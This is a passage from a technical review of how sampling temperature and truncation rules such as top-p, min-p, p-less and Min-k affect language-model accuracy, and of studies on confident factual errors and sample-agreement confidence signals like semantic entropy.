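The results don't rule out a gain. La Rosa calculated a 95% upper bound of 9.0 points on the largest gain among those comparisons, and an improvement of that size would be worthwhile. Llama-3.1-8B was also an exception at an ordinary temperature. It had already lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro by $T=1$, and min-p and top-nσ each recovered about 11.

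Each task had only 50 questions, repeated three times, which is why the bound is so wide. The MMLU-Pro questions were the first 50 in the test file, which is sorted by subject, so all of them were about business. A second set from all 14 subjects gave similar results for the three models tested on it, with drops of 43 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 for Gemma-3-12B. The main experiments also turned off the long "thinking" that many current models do before answering. In a small check with thinking on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro, whereas it lost 3 with thinking off.

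A developer can detect this kind of fragility without an answer key by sampling responses at two temperatures and counting how many at each reach the length limit or omit the final-answer sentence. If the counts barely differ, a truncation rule will probably recover little accuracy.

### Collapse at higher temperatures

Even the robust models collapse at high enough temperatures. La Rosa raised the temperature to 2.0 for three models, and all of them lost more than half of their accuracy without truncation. Top-p delayed the collapse to higher temperatures in half of the combinations of model and task, min-p delayed it further, and top-nσ prevented it at every temperature tested.

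Roush and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer tasks, using 29 open-weight models in all. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B worked as a coding agent, running commands and editing files to fix 100 real software problems. At $T=1$ it fixed between 33 and 37 of them under every rule. At $T=2$ it fixed none with top-p or top-k, 16 with min-p, 50 with p-less and 51 with top-nσ. One stray character can make a command unreadable. At $T=1.5$ the agent issued an average of 6.6 malformed commands per task with top-p and 0.08 with top-nσ.

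When temperature is applied before truncation, a high value evens out the probabilities of the reasonable tokens and also lets unreasonable ones through. To separate these effects, Roush and colleagues chose the kept tokens at $T=1$ and then sampled among them at temperatures up to 3. A judge model rated the resulting text from 1 to 10. With min-p and p-less, quality stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 even at $T=3$, whereas the usual order gave 1.1 or 1.2. The drop in quality therefore comes mainly from the extra tokens. Reversing the order helped top-p less because it keeps many unlikely tokens at uncertain steps even at $T=1$. At that temperature, it kept a median of 2 tokens but a mean of 73.

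When temperature was applied before top-p, every threshold tested, even the strictest, scored below 1.5 by $T=1.6$. Min-p at 0.3 still scored above 4 at $T=2.5$, which makes sense because at that temperature it keeps the same tokens as min-p at 0.05 would at $T=1$.

The design of some models seems to reduce the problem. At $T=1.5$, Gemma-4-31B fixed about half of the software problems under every rule. In a separate writing test, top-p kept a median of one token for Gemma, compared with medians between 28,000 and 143,000 for three other models. Roush and colleagues suspect that a cap on Gemma's logits keeps its distribution sharp, but they didn't test this. Differences in how quickly the tail grows could also explain why only some of La Rosa's models were fragile.

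### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p mainly for creative writing at high temperatures, but they also claimed that it gives more accurate answers. These are their GSM8K results for Mistral 7B:

| Decoder | T=0.7 | T=1 | T=1.5 | T=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

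Min-p clearly slows the decline, but top-p at $T=0.7$ scores best, so someone who only wants correct answers has no reason to accept 18.4% at $T=1.5$.

The other accuracy test was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Mistral 7B scored 29.2% with min-p at $T=0.7$ and 24.6% at $T=3$, while its score with top-p fell from 29.0% to 0.5%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model showed little knowledge of these subjects at any temperature. Min-p scored higher than top-p at $T=3$ mostly because the model still named an option.

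*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) challenged the claims made for min-p. Schaeffer (2025) recalls in a blog post with the same title that the work began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student concluded that all the rules performed about equally and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

A rule that gets more tuning has more chances to produce a lucky high score. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared top-k, top-p and min-p on GSM8K using an equal number of settings for each. They ran Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma models at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six thresholds per rule. For each rule, they drew between 1 and 100 settings at random, took the best score, repeated this 150 times and averaged the results. Min-p matched the other rules or did slightly worse.

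The min-p team objected that Schaeffer and colleagues had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues said the command they used came from the min-p team's own public notebook. They repeated the experiment with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now led for 2 of 12 models.

The two sides also disagree about whether people preferred min-p. In the original study, 54 participants rated stories for quality and diversity, and Nguyen and colleagues reported a statistically significant advantage for min-p over top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper's first version had left out the scores for sampling without truncation, a third of the data. The reported test also pooled data from a condition with top-p at 0.1, which usually keeps only one token. Top-p's three stories were therefore nearly identical, and their diversity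 score was 2.4 out of 10 at $T=1$. In the remaining condition, min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons, or in 1 after correcting for the 12 tests.

Nguyen and colleagues, who developed min-p, added the missing scores and ran a second human study with looser top-p thresholds. They say the second study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the same data differently, because min-p led only at settings where it scored lower than it did at other settings.

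Much of the dispute over accuracy is about which temperatures to use when comparing rules. Nguyen and colleagues defend using the same temperature for every rule because users often choose a temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues let each rule use its best temperature, which on GSM8K is usually low, leaving truncation little to remove. Their method therefore can't detect an advantage that exists only at $T=1.5$. Both results are compatible with La Rosa's finding that truncation reduced the damage from high temperatures without raising the best achievable score. The study by Roush and colleagues, which shares three authors with the min-p paper, also found that most rules perform about the same at $T=1$.

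Min-p's critics have the stronger case on factual accuracy, because the evidence doesn't show that min-p makes answers more accurate than lowering the temperature does. Min-p is still a useful safeguard for someone who needs a high temperature for variety.

### p-less sampling and Min-k

The newer rules try to remove the need to choose a threshold. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, keep every token that satisfies

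$$p_i \ge \sum_j p_j^2$$

Tan and colleagues set the minimum probability for a token at the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. This sum is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. If the model's probabilities were an accurate guide to the right token, it would also be the chance that a random draw is right. The threshold is high when the model is confident and low when it is unsure, so the user does not have to set it.

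That reasoning fails when the model is confidently wrong. In the Australian example, the sum at $T=1$ is $0.25 + 0.1225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.385$. Canberra's probability is only 0.35, so p-less removes it and always outputs Sydney, as greedy decoding does. At $T=2$, the sum falls to 0.296 and p-less keeps Canberra, whose probability is now 0.32. La Rosa says p-less keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but this example shows that is incorrect when temperature is applied first.

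Tan and colleagues scored each rule by its average accuracy over temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B averaged 56% with p-less, 52% with min-p and 44% with top-p. Llama-3-70B averaged 93%, 92% and 87% with the same three rules, in that order. These averages favor rules that stay accurate at high temperatures, which few people would use for arithmetic. For the two smaller models at temperatures below $T=1$, Tan and colleagues describe p-less only as competitive with the other rules.

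The strictness of p-less can reduce accuracy in long reasoning. Roush and colleagues gave small thinking models competition mathematics problems at $T=0.6$, with up to 32,000 tokens per problem. P-less scored 31.2% on one set of problems and 43.6% on another, while top-p scored 42.4% and 57.2%. Greedy decoding also did poorly, at 30.6% and 42.1%, because more than half of its reasoning traces ended in a loop. P-less usually keeps only one token, so it probably fails for the same reason. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a truncation rule changing accuracy at an ordinary temperature.

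Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, look for a cliff in the ranked logits, meaning a sharp drop between the plausible tokens and the rest. Their rule keeps the top $k$ tokens, where

$$k = \arg\max_i \frac{z_i - z_{i+1}}{i\,(z_{\max} - z_{\min})}$$

Dividing by $i$ favors drops near the top of the ranking. In the Australian example, the three possible cuts score 0.15, 0.27 and 0.10, so Min-k cuts after Canberra. Temperature scales the numerator and denominator equally, so it doesn't change $k$. A separate safeguard keeps more tokens when the logits are nearly flat. Temperature would affect this safeguard if the decoder applied it to scaled logits, but Min-k truncates before scaling.

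These are some of the GSM8K results that Ding and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B:

| Rule | T=1 | T=2 | T=3 | T=10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 75.4% | 54.1% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Top-p | 76.3% | 46.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Min-p | 75.4% | 62.7% | 28.8% | 0% |
| Top-nσ | 75.4% | 73.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| Min-k | 77.4% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.8% |

The comparison favors Min-k because it changes both the truncation rule and the order in which truncation and temperature are applied. Min-k truncates before temperature, while the paper describes top-p and min-p as letting in more tokens as the temperature rises, which happens only when temperature is applied first. The reordering experiment by Roush and colleagues suggests that min-p would perform much better at high temperatures if it also truncated first. Min-k's lead over top-nσ, which is already independent of temperature, is small. People who compared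 200 pairs of texts preferred Min-k in 75 and top-nσ in 67, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### From reasoning to facts

GSM8K, competition mathematics and coding mostly test whether a model can carry out a chain of steps. A model that follows every step correctly may still invent a date, so these scores are weak evidence about hallucination.

Tan and colleagues also used two multiple-choice datasets that come closer to testing knowledge, CSQA for common sense and QASC for school science. Llama-3-70B's average score on CSQA over the same temperatures was 82% with either p-less or min-p and 71% with top-p. But the model only has to recognize the answer among the options, and the average again includes temperatures at which top-p keeps much of the vocabulary.

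Roush and colleagues tested reading from a supplied text by hiding 16 labeled numbers in novels and asking the models for each one. At $T=1$ the rules did about equally well at every length. At $T=1.5$, in texts of a million tokens, accuracy was 75% with top-nσ, 73% with min-p, 59% with top-p and 48% without truncation. The model was less sure in longer texts, with the entropy of the answer's first token under greedy decoding rising from 0.02 at 8,000 tokens to 0.37 in the longest. The researchers think that this uncertainty led to wrong digits under the looser rules. Unlike the word salad in the other tests, a wrong digit gives a specific false answer that a reader can't spot. Every number was in the text, so the test doesn't measure how often a model invents an answer to a question that has none.

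Truncation may have helped at $T=1$ on LongBench v2, which has 503 questions about documents of up to 120,000 tokens. Accuracy was 39.5% with top-nσ and 36.6% with top-p. The gap is small, but LongBench v2 is the only benchmark in that study where the strict rules led at the default temperature.

Lee and colleagues' experiments on free continuations give more direct evidence about factual accuracy. Greedy decoding and factual-nucleus sampling both reduced named-entity errors, but the models were older and had no post-training.

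Strict truncation may also remove rare facts. Ding and colleagues warn that any rule can remove the right answer when its probability is as low as that of the noise. For example, if a model gives an obscure but correct name a probability of 3% and a wrong one 60%, min-p at 0.1 removes every token below 6%, including the correct name. This makes little difference to a single answer, because plain sampling would have produced the name only 3% of the time. But after truncation the name can't appear however many times the user asks, so repeated samples no longer show that the model gave it any probability.

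## Resampling studies of confident errors made at low temperature

Greedy decoding removes errors caused by sampling a less probable wrong answer, but it repeats every error where the model's most probable answer is wrong, like the 40 fixed errors in the earlier example of 100 questions. Some of these wrong answers have a probability close to 1, so a user can't detect them by checking the model's confidence.

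A confident error can have several causes. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but fail to produce it when the question is worded a certain way. It may also open with a wrong "yes" or "no" and then write an explanation that fits. Researchers try to separate these causes by re-asking questions that a model got wrong at low temperature, either with more random sampling or in different words.

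### Confident errors before and after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that post-training is a main cause of confident errors. They put 22,267 questions to five pairs of open-weight models, each pair consisting of a base model and the instruct model (assistant) made from it. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which covers obscure people and things as well as famous ones. All the models used greedy decoding. The measure of confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's $n$ tokens:

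$$\bar p = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n}$$

An answer counted as confident if $\bar p$ was at least 0.95.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, instruct | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
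| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. This increase overstates the loss of reliability, because the instruct models also gave 1.7 to 3.6 times as many confident right answers. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, are a fairer measure. When a base model was at least 95% confident, it was wrong 3% or 4% of the time, which is about the rate that confidence implies. At the same confidence level, the instruct models were wrong 11% to 26% of the time.

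In one example, Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with a mean probability of 0.987. The capital is Regina, but Saskatoon is the larger city, so this is an observed case of the same kind of error as naming Sydney the capital of Australia.

The base and instruct models had different prompts, which could account for part of the gap, so Huang and colleagues reran three instruct models without the chat formatting. They concluded that the changed weights explain most of the increase in confident errors, but their counts support this only for Mistral-7B, and narrowly. Removing the formatting eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. The comparison is inexact because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the stripped prompt had none. Without the formatting, the instruct models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident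 errors as their base models, so formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Which stage of training adds them

Post-training usually has several stages, and the developers of Tülu 3, an assistant built from Llama-3.1-8B, published a version of the model after each one. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Last comes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Huang and colleagues put the same questions to every version:

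| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length doesn't explain the increase.

In a second family, built from an older Mistral-7B, the number of confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after fine-tuning and 655 after DPO. The drop after fine-tuning is an artifact of the model answering in full sentences, where ordinary words with several possible alternatives pulled the mean probability below the 0.95 threshold. With the threshold at 0.80, the fine-tuned model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model made 1,341.

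Huang and colleagues put much of the blame on the DPO loss, which for one pair of answers is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so training always favors a wider gap, even when the model has no knowledge that would justify it. However, the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ shrinks quickly, and at $\beta\Delta = 3.8$ it is about 4% as strong as at zero.

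In the researchers' own training runs, Mistral-7B's instruct version started with 1,615 confident errors. One pass of DPO over 3,000 pairs raised the count only to 1,630, while eight passes raised it to 2,409. When they capped $\beta\Delta$, the count after eight passes was 1,559. Heavy preference training can create confident errors, but most of this model's errors were present before the experiment.

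### Asking again at higher temperatures

Huang and colleagues tested whether confident errors persist under random sampling. They took 1,000 such errors from the instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Same false answer, Mistral-7B | Right answer, Mistral-7B | Same false answer, Qwen3-8B | Right answer, Qwen3-8B |
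|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

Raising the temperature mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. At $T=1$, Mistral-7B gave the right answer in 12% of samples and some other wrong or incoherent answer in 44%. The 12% overstates the benefit of high temperatures, because the test contains only questions that greedy decoding got wrong, so accuracy could only rise. Fastowski and colleagues did the opposite in their experiment, keeping only questions that greedy decoding got right.

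If a model keeps giving the same false answer, agreement among samples can't reveal the error. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy, which measures how far samples differ in meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on instruct models, close to chance. They don't specify which answers these two figures cover. Their detailed comparison of signals covers only answers with $\bar p$ of at least 0.95, where agreement scored 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B. Right and wrong answers in that group should both repeat in nearly every sample, so agreement can't separate them well. If the 0.51 comes from the same group, it doesn't mean that semantic entropy is useless for instruct models in general.

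### Problems with the numbers

Several of the paper's figures conflict. The base version of Mistral-7B-v0.3 makes 97 confident errors in the main results and 63 in two other tables. (The count of 186 is for v0.1, an earlier release.) The base version of Llama-3.1-8B has three counts, 38, 23 and 63. For Qwen3-8B, post-training multiplies confident errors by 35 in one table and by 10 in another. In the main results, post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42%, but the breakdown by dataset implies a rise from 36% to 48%. Different prompts could explain some of these conflicts, but Huang and colleagues don't reconcile them. Post-training sharply increases confident errors in every set of figures, so the increase itself is much better supported than its size.

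The resampling results have a more basic problem. At $T=1$ without truncation, the chance of drawing exactly the same answer again is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(\text{same answer}) = \bar p^{\,n} \ge 0.95^n$$

For a three-token answer, that is at least 86%. At $T=0.7$ it should be at least 93%, because lowering the temperature raises the probability of each leading token. The reported figures for Mistral-7B are 44% and 68%. With top-p at 0.9 and $T=0.7$, only one token can remain at each step of a three-token confident answer if the software applies temperature first, as most does. Every sample should then be identical, but the reported figure is 67.8%.

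Sixteen-token answers would resolve the conflict, since $0.95^{16}$ is about 0.44. But the prompts asked for the name alone, and the correct answers averaged 4.5 tokens. At that length, the probability of the whole answer would still be at least 79%. If the models did write sixteen tokens, the errors may not have been very confident, because a sentence with fifteen certain tokens and a name at 0.44 also has a mean probability of 0.95.

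Another possible explanation is that the percentages count errors that came back in all ten samples, which is one way to read the paper's main text. Short answers could then produce 44%, because $0.86^{10}$ is only about 0.22. However, the ten samples have an average entropy of 1.34 at $T=1$ in the same table, and short confident answers would have an entropy of 0.46 at most. Huang and colleagues have published their code, so rerunning the test could settle the matter. Until then, the 68% and 72% are weak evidence about how persistent confident errors are. The formula implies that short confident errors should be even more persistent.

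### Missing knowledge or failed retrieval

Resampling a question with the same wording can't show whether a model lacks a fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, therefore varied the wording as well. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA (another set of short factual questions) that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. They repeated each question with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings: greedy, and temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7 with top-p at 0.80 or 0.95. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the knowledge as accessible. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, the knowledge was probably missing or inaccessible.

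With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were accessible, 36% were not, and the model expressed doubt about the remaining 2%. Decoding settings had little effect on an error's category. Llama produced identical text across settings only 34% of the time, but its errors stayed in the same category 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend running the test with greedy or low-temperature decoding and varying the paraphrases.

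A single right answer is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. For the median accessible question, Gemma answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each try has a 65% chance of at least one right answer in ten tries, so the 62% probably includes some lucky guesses.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) set a much stricter standard in *HACK*. They asked three base models each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at $T=0.5$, and counted a model as knowing the answer only if all six attempts were right. On TriviaQA, the models were right every time on about 66% of questions and wrong every time on about 30%. On Natural Questions, the shares were about 32% and 63%. Only 3% to 5% of questions had mixed results.

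Accuracy could therefore change on only about one question in twenty between greedy decoding and $T=0.5$, which helps explain the flat temperature sweeps described earlier. Answers to the other questions may still have differed between samples, since a model that is wrong six times can name six different people.

A model that never gives the right answer may still assign it some probability. Huang and colleagues examined cases of confident error and found that the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 5 or 6 on TriviaQA. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, the median rank was 16 for Qwen3-8B and 42 for Mistral-7B. Top-k sampling with k = 40 would therefore remove the right token in at least half of Mistral's PopQA cases.

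The right token's rank makes it look more likely than it is. If its logit is $g$ below the wrong token's, its probability at temperature $T$ is $e^{-g/T}$ times the wrong token's. The typical gap was about 5 when the right token was among the top five, and the average over all confident errors was about 10.

| Temperature | Right token relative to wrong one, gap of 5 | Right token relative to wrong one, gap of 10 |
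|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 0.00006% |
| 1.0 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 1.5 | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| 2.0 | 8.2% | 0.7% |

The right token has a noticeable chance of being sampled only at $T=2$, where many models produce gibberish without strict truncation, which would usually remove the right token too. These gaps are also hard to reconcile with the report that Mistral-7B gave the right answer in 12% of samples at $T=1$.

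Changing the temperature cannot add knowledge that the model lacks. A higher temperature can still help if the model has several weak guesses, because the samples will then differ, which is a sign of guessing, whereas at a lower temperature the model repeats a single guess.

Allowing models to decline can have a larger effect. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors that were confident and inaccessible fell from 36% to 4%. This drop doesn't mean that the models usually declined, because a single expression of doubt in any version was enough to move an error out of that group. Huang and colleagues tried a similar instruction on equal numbers of confident right and wrong answers. It eliminated 75% of Qwen3-8B's confident errors, but also 35% of its right answers. For Mistral-7B, it eliminated only 8% of the errors and 3% of the right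 answers.

### Certain and wrong about a known fact

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model knows the answer, gives a different one and is certain of it. Their test had three steps:

1. They kept a question only if the model passed the same test of knowledge, with six right answers out of six.
2. They asked it again with greedy decoding after a harmless introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project.
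3. If the answer was now wrong, they measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy.

After the child's introduction, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to 3.5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew the answers to, and its instruct version did so for 7.5%. In 10% to 40% of such errors, depending on the model and the measure, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

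Here too, post-training made the model more certain of its errors. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruct model's errors had one of at least 0.9. This supports the direction of Huang and colleagues' result, and is useful because it comes from a different team using a different measure of confidence.

The confident errors recurred under a different introduction more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a second introduction, about two students preparing for an exam. For Mistral's instruct version on TriviaQA, 36% of the confident errors from the two runs combined appeared under both introductions, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors.

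However, some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. At least two of the six examples printed in the paper are defensible. Asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, Gemma answered "species richness", the standard term. Gemma's instruct version named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a role she played in the 2018 remake. In a manual check for *HACK*, the same group's follow-up, only one of 40 answers marked wrong was essentially right, so labeling errors probably don't account for most of the cases.

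Simhi and colleagues also compared semantic entropy at two sampling temperatures and found even more errors made with certainty at $T=0.5$ than at $T=1$. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon isn't specific to one temperature. The increase at $T=0.5$ is partly a product of the measurement, since cooler samples tend to agree more regardless of what the model knows, as in the Australian example. A developer who samples at 0.5 to look for signs of doubt will therefore tend to miss more of these errors than one who samples at 1.

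Changing the temperature can help with less certain errors, where the known answer still has a fair share of the probability, but it does almost nothing for more certain ones. For example, Mistral's instruct version named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* with a first-token probability of 0.99, so sampling at $T=1$ would produce a different first token in only about one of every 100 samples.

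Rewording the question is a better test, because the model has already given the right answer under another prompt. But telling the model to be careful isn't enough, since prompts that demanded accuracy in *HACK* still led to wrong answers on 4% to 12% of known questions. Llama-3.1-8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

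### Early commitment

A model can also give a false answer because it answers before working anything out. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described this in ChatGPT and GPT-4, both closed models, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to solve, such as whether a number is prime or whether a list of flights connects two cities. With greedy decoding, both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83%.

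After a wrong first word, the models generated false claims to support it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. On average across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could therefore reject these claims, but made them anyway to stay consistent with their first word.

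The error rates are less useful for judging how common the problem is, because every question in a set had the same right answer. A model that habitually answered "No" would fail the whole set of primes, which may be why GPT-4 did much worse than chance.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 left the error rates almost unchanged, at 59% for ChatGPT and 82% for GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues didn't test top-k or top-p, but argued that these could only make early commitment to an answer more likely. Suppose that, when asked whether 9677 is prime, a model gives "No" a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.06 and "Let's" 0.04, and only "Let's" would begin a calculation. Top-p at 0.95 removes "Let's" and raises "No" to 0.94, without changing the odds between "No" and "Yes". Neither top-p nor top-k can remove "No" after the model has generated it.

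A higher temperature makes the other openings more likely. In this example, $T=1.5$ raises the probability of "Let's" to about 10%, but the same temperature then applies to every step of the calculation, where a single stray token can make the result wrong.

Asking for the reasoning first worked far better. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the error rate fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Many current models reason before they answer by default, so they are less exposed to a wrong first word, but they can still build on a mistake made partway through. GPT-4 got 58 questions wrong even with this prompt, and 55 of those answers involved a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately.

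## Experiments on confidence measured by agreement among samples

Agreement among samples cannot reveal a false answer that a model repeats every time, but many errors vary from sample to sample. Agreement also depends on the temperature, and researchers have found the best temperature for this signal to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

### From ten answers to one number

Self-consistency and semantic entropy both start by sampling several answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times at $T=1$. It writes "Sydney" three times, "It's Sydney" twice, "Canberra" three times, and "The capital is Canberra" and "Melbourne" once each.

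1. The software groups the answers by meaning, which gives five for Sydney, four for Canberra and one for Melbourne.
2. It divides each count by ten to get shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.
3. Self-consistency outputs the answer with the largest share, Sydney, with a confidence of 0.5.
4. Semantic entropy combines all the shares:

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.94$$

Skipping the grouping would leave five different strings and an entropy of 1.50. The extra 0.56 would reflect only the choice of wording.

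Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They use a small language model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another, and they group two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. When they labeled 300 answers by hand, the grouping was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. They weight each group of answers by the probabilities assigned by the model that generated them, which requires access to those probabilities, whereas counting the answers in each group requires only their text.

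The choice of formula matters little. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) compared weighted entropy, counted entropy and self-consistency on tasks where a model writes a command for a program to run. The average AUROCs of the two entropies were within 0.01 of each other, and self-consistency either matched counted entropy or was about 0.01 lower.

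How the samples are grouped matters much more. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these commands, grouping samples that imply each other, as Kuhn and colleagues do, gave an AUROC of 0.60, while grouping only identical strings gave 0.75. Commands don't imply one another the way sentences do. Ye and colleagues did slightly better still, on average, by also grouping commands that differ only in the order of their inputs.

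Some answers are neither the same nor completely different. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, give the example of "Olympia" and "Greece" as answers to a question about which city had Zeus as its patron. They therefore score the similarity of every pair of answers and treat the answers as a network with links of different strengths. The uncertainty is

$$U = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

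where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of a matrix (the normalized graph Laplacian) that describes the network. If every pair is either identical or unrelated in meaning, $U$ is simply the number of groups. Partial similarity gives values in between.

The number of groups alone helps predict whether an answer is correct. For the largest model that Kuhn and colleagues tested, ten samples formed 1.89 groups on average when the model answered a TriviaQA question correctly and 3.89 when it didn't. Counting groups gave an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the samples formed only 1.77 groups on average when the model answered incorrectly. Counting groups gave 0.66 there, and semantic entropy gave 0.77.

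### Why very low and very high temperatures fail

At $T=0$, all ten samples agree on every question. Every answer gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

A very high temperature makes samples differ even when the model knows the answer. Suppose a model gives a known answer a probability of 0.95 and five alternatives 0.01 each. On another question it is guessing, and gives its leading guess 0.6 and four alternatives 0.1 each. This is how often each leading answer appears:

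| Temperature | Known answer | Leading guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 45% |
| 2 | 66% | 38% |
| 3 | 48% | 31% |

The gap is widest near $T=1.25$, at about 37 points. As the temperature rises without limit, all options become equally likely. The known answer's share falls to a sixth and the guess's to a fifth, so the known answer looks less certain only because its question has one more option. A real vocabulary has many thousands of alternatives at every step, so at high temperatures samples disagree on almost every question.

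### Opposite results from two early sweeps

Kuhn and colleagues tested base OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy worked best on TriviaQA at $T=0.5$. Higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate, and 0.5 gave the best balance. They argue that earlier work underestimated related signals by sampling at $T=1$. Farquhar and colleagues, however, used $T=1$ in a 2024 version of the method.

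Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, got the opposite pattern from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a closed model. These are the AUROCs of semantic entropy on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Temperature | TriviaQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.579 | 0.548 |
| 0.7 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| 1.4 | 0.732 | 0.773 |

The standard errors are about 0.05, so the overall rise is probably real, but the small step from 0.7 to 1.0 could be noise.

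The gain seems to come from a minority of questions. On TriviaQA, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.4 increased semantic entropy for only 26% of them. Song and colleagues count this against semantic entropy because they propose judging signals by how consistently they rise with temperature. That is a strange test of a confidence signal, because temperature doesn't change what the model has learned. A signal that didn't change with temperature would score zero, even if it detected errors well.

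The sweep also shows that the choice of temperature can favor one method in a comparison. Song and colleagues introduce their own signal, Inv-Entropy, and their main comparison gives semantic entropy an AUROC of 0.579 on TriviaQA. This matches semantic entropy's score at $T=0.3$, its lowest in the sweep. Inv-Entropy leads semantic entropy by 0.29 at that temperature but by only 0.08 at $T=1.4$.

### Which answer the score describes

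In many experiments, researchers mark the model's greedy answer right or wrong, then measure confidence by the agreement among ten samples drawn at a higher temperature. A product could work the same way, showing the user the greedy answer while generating the samples in the background.

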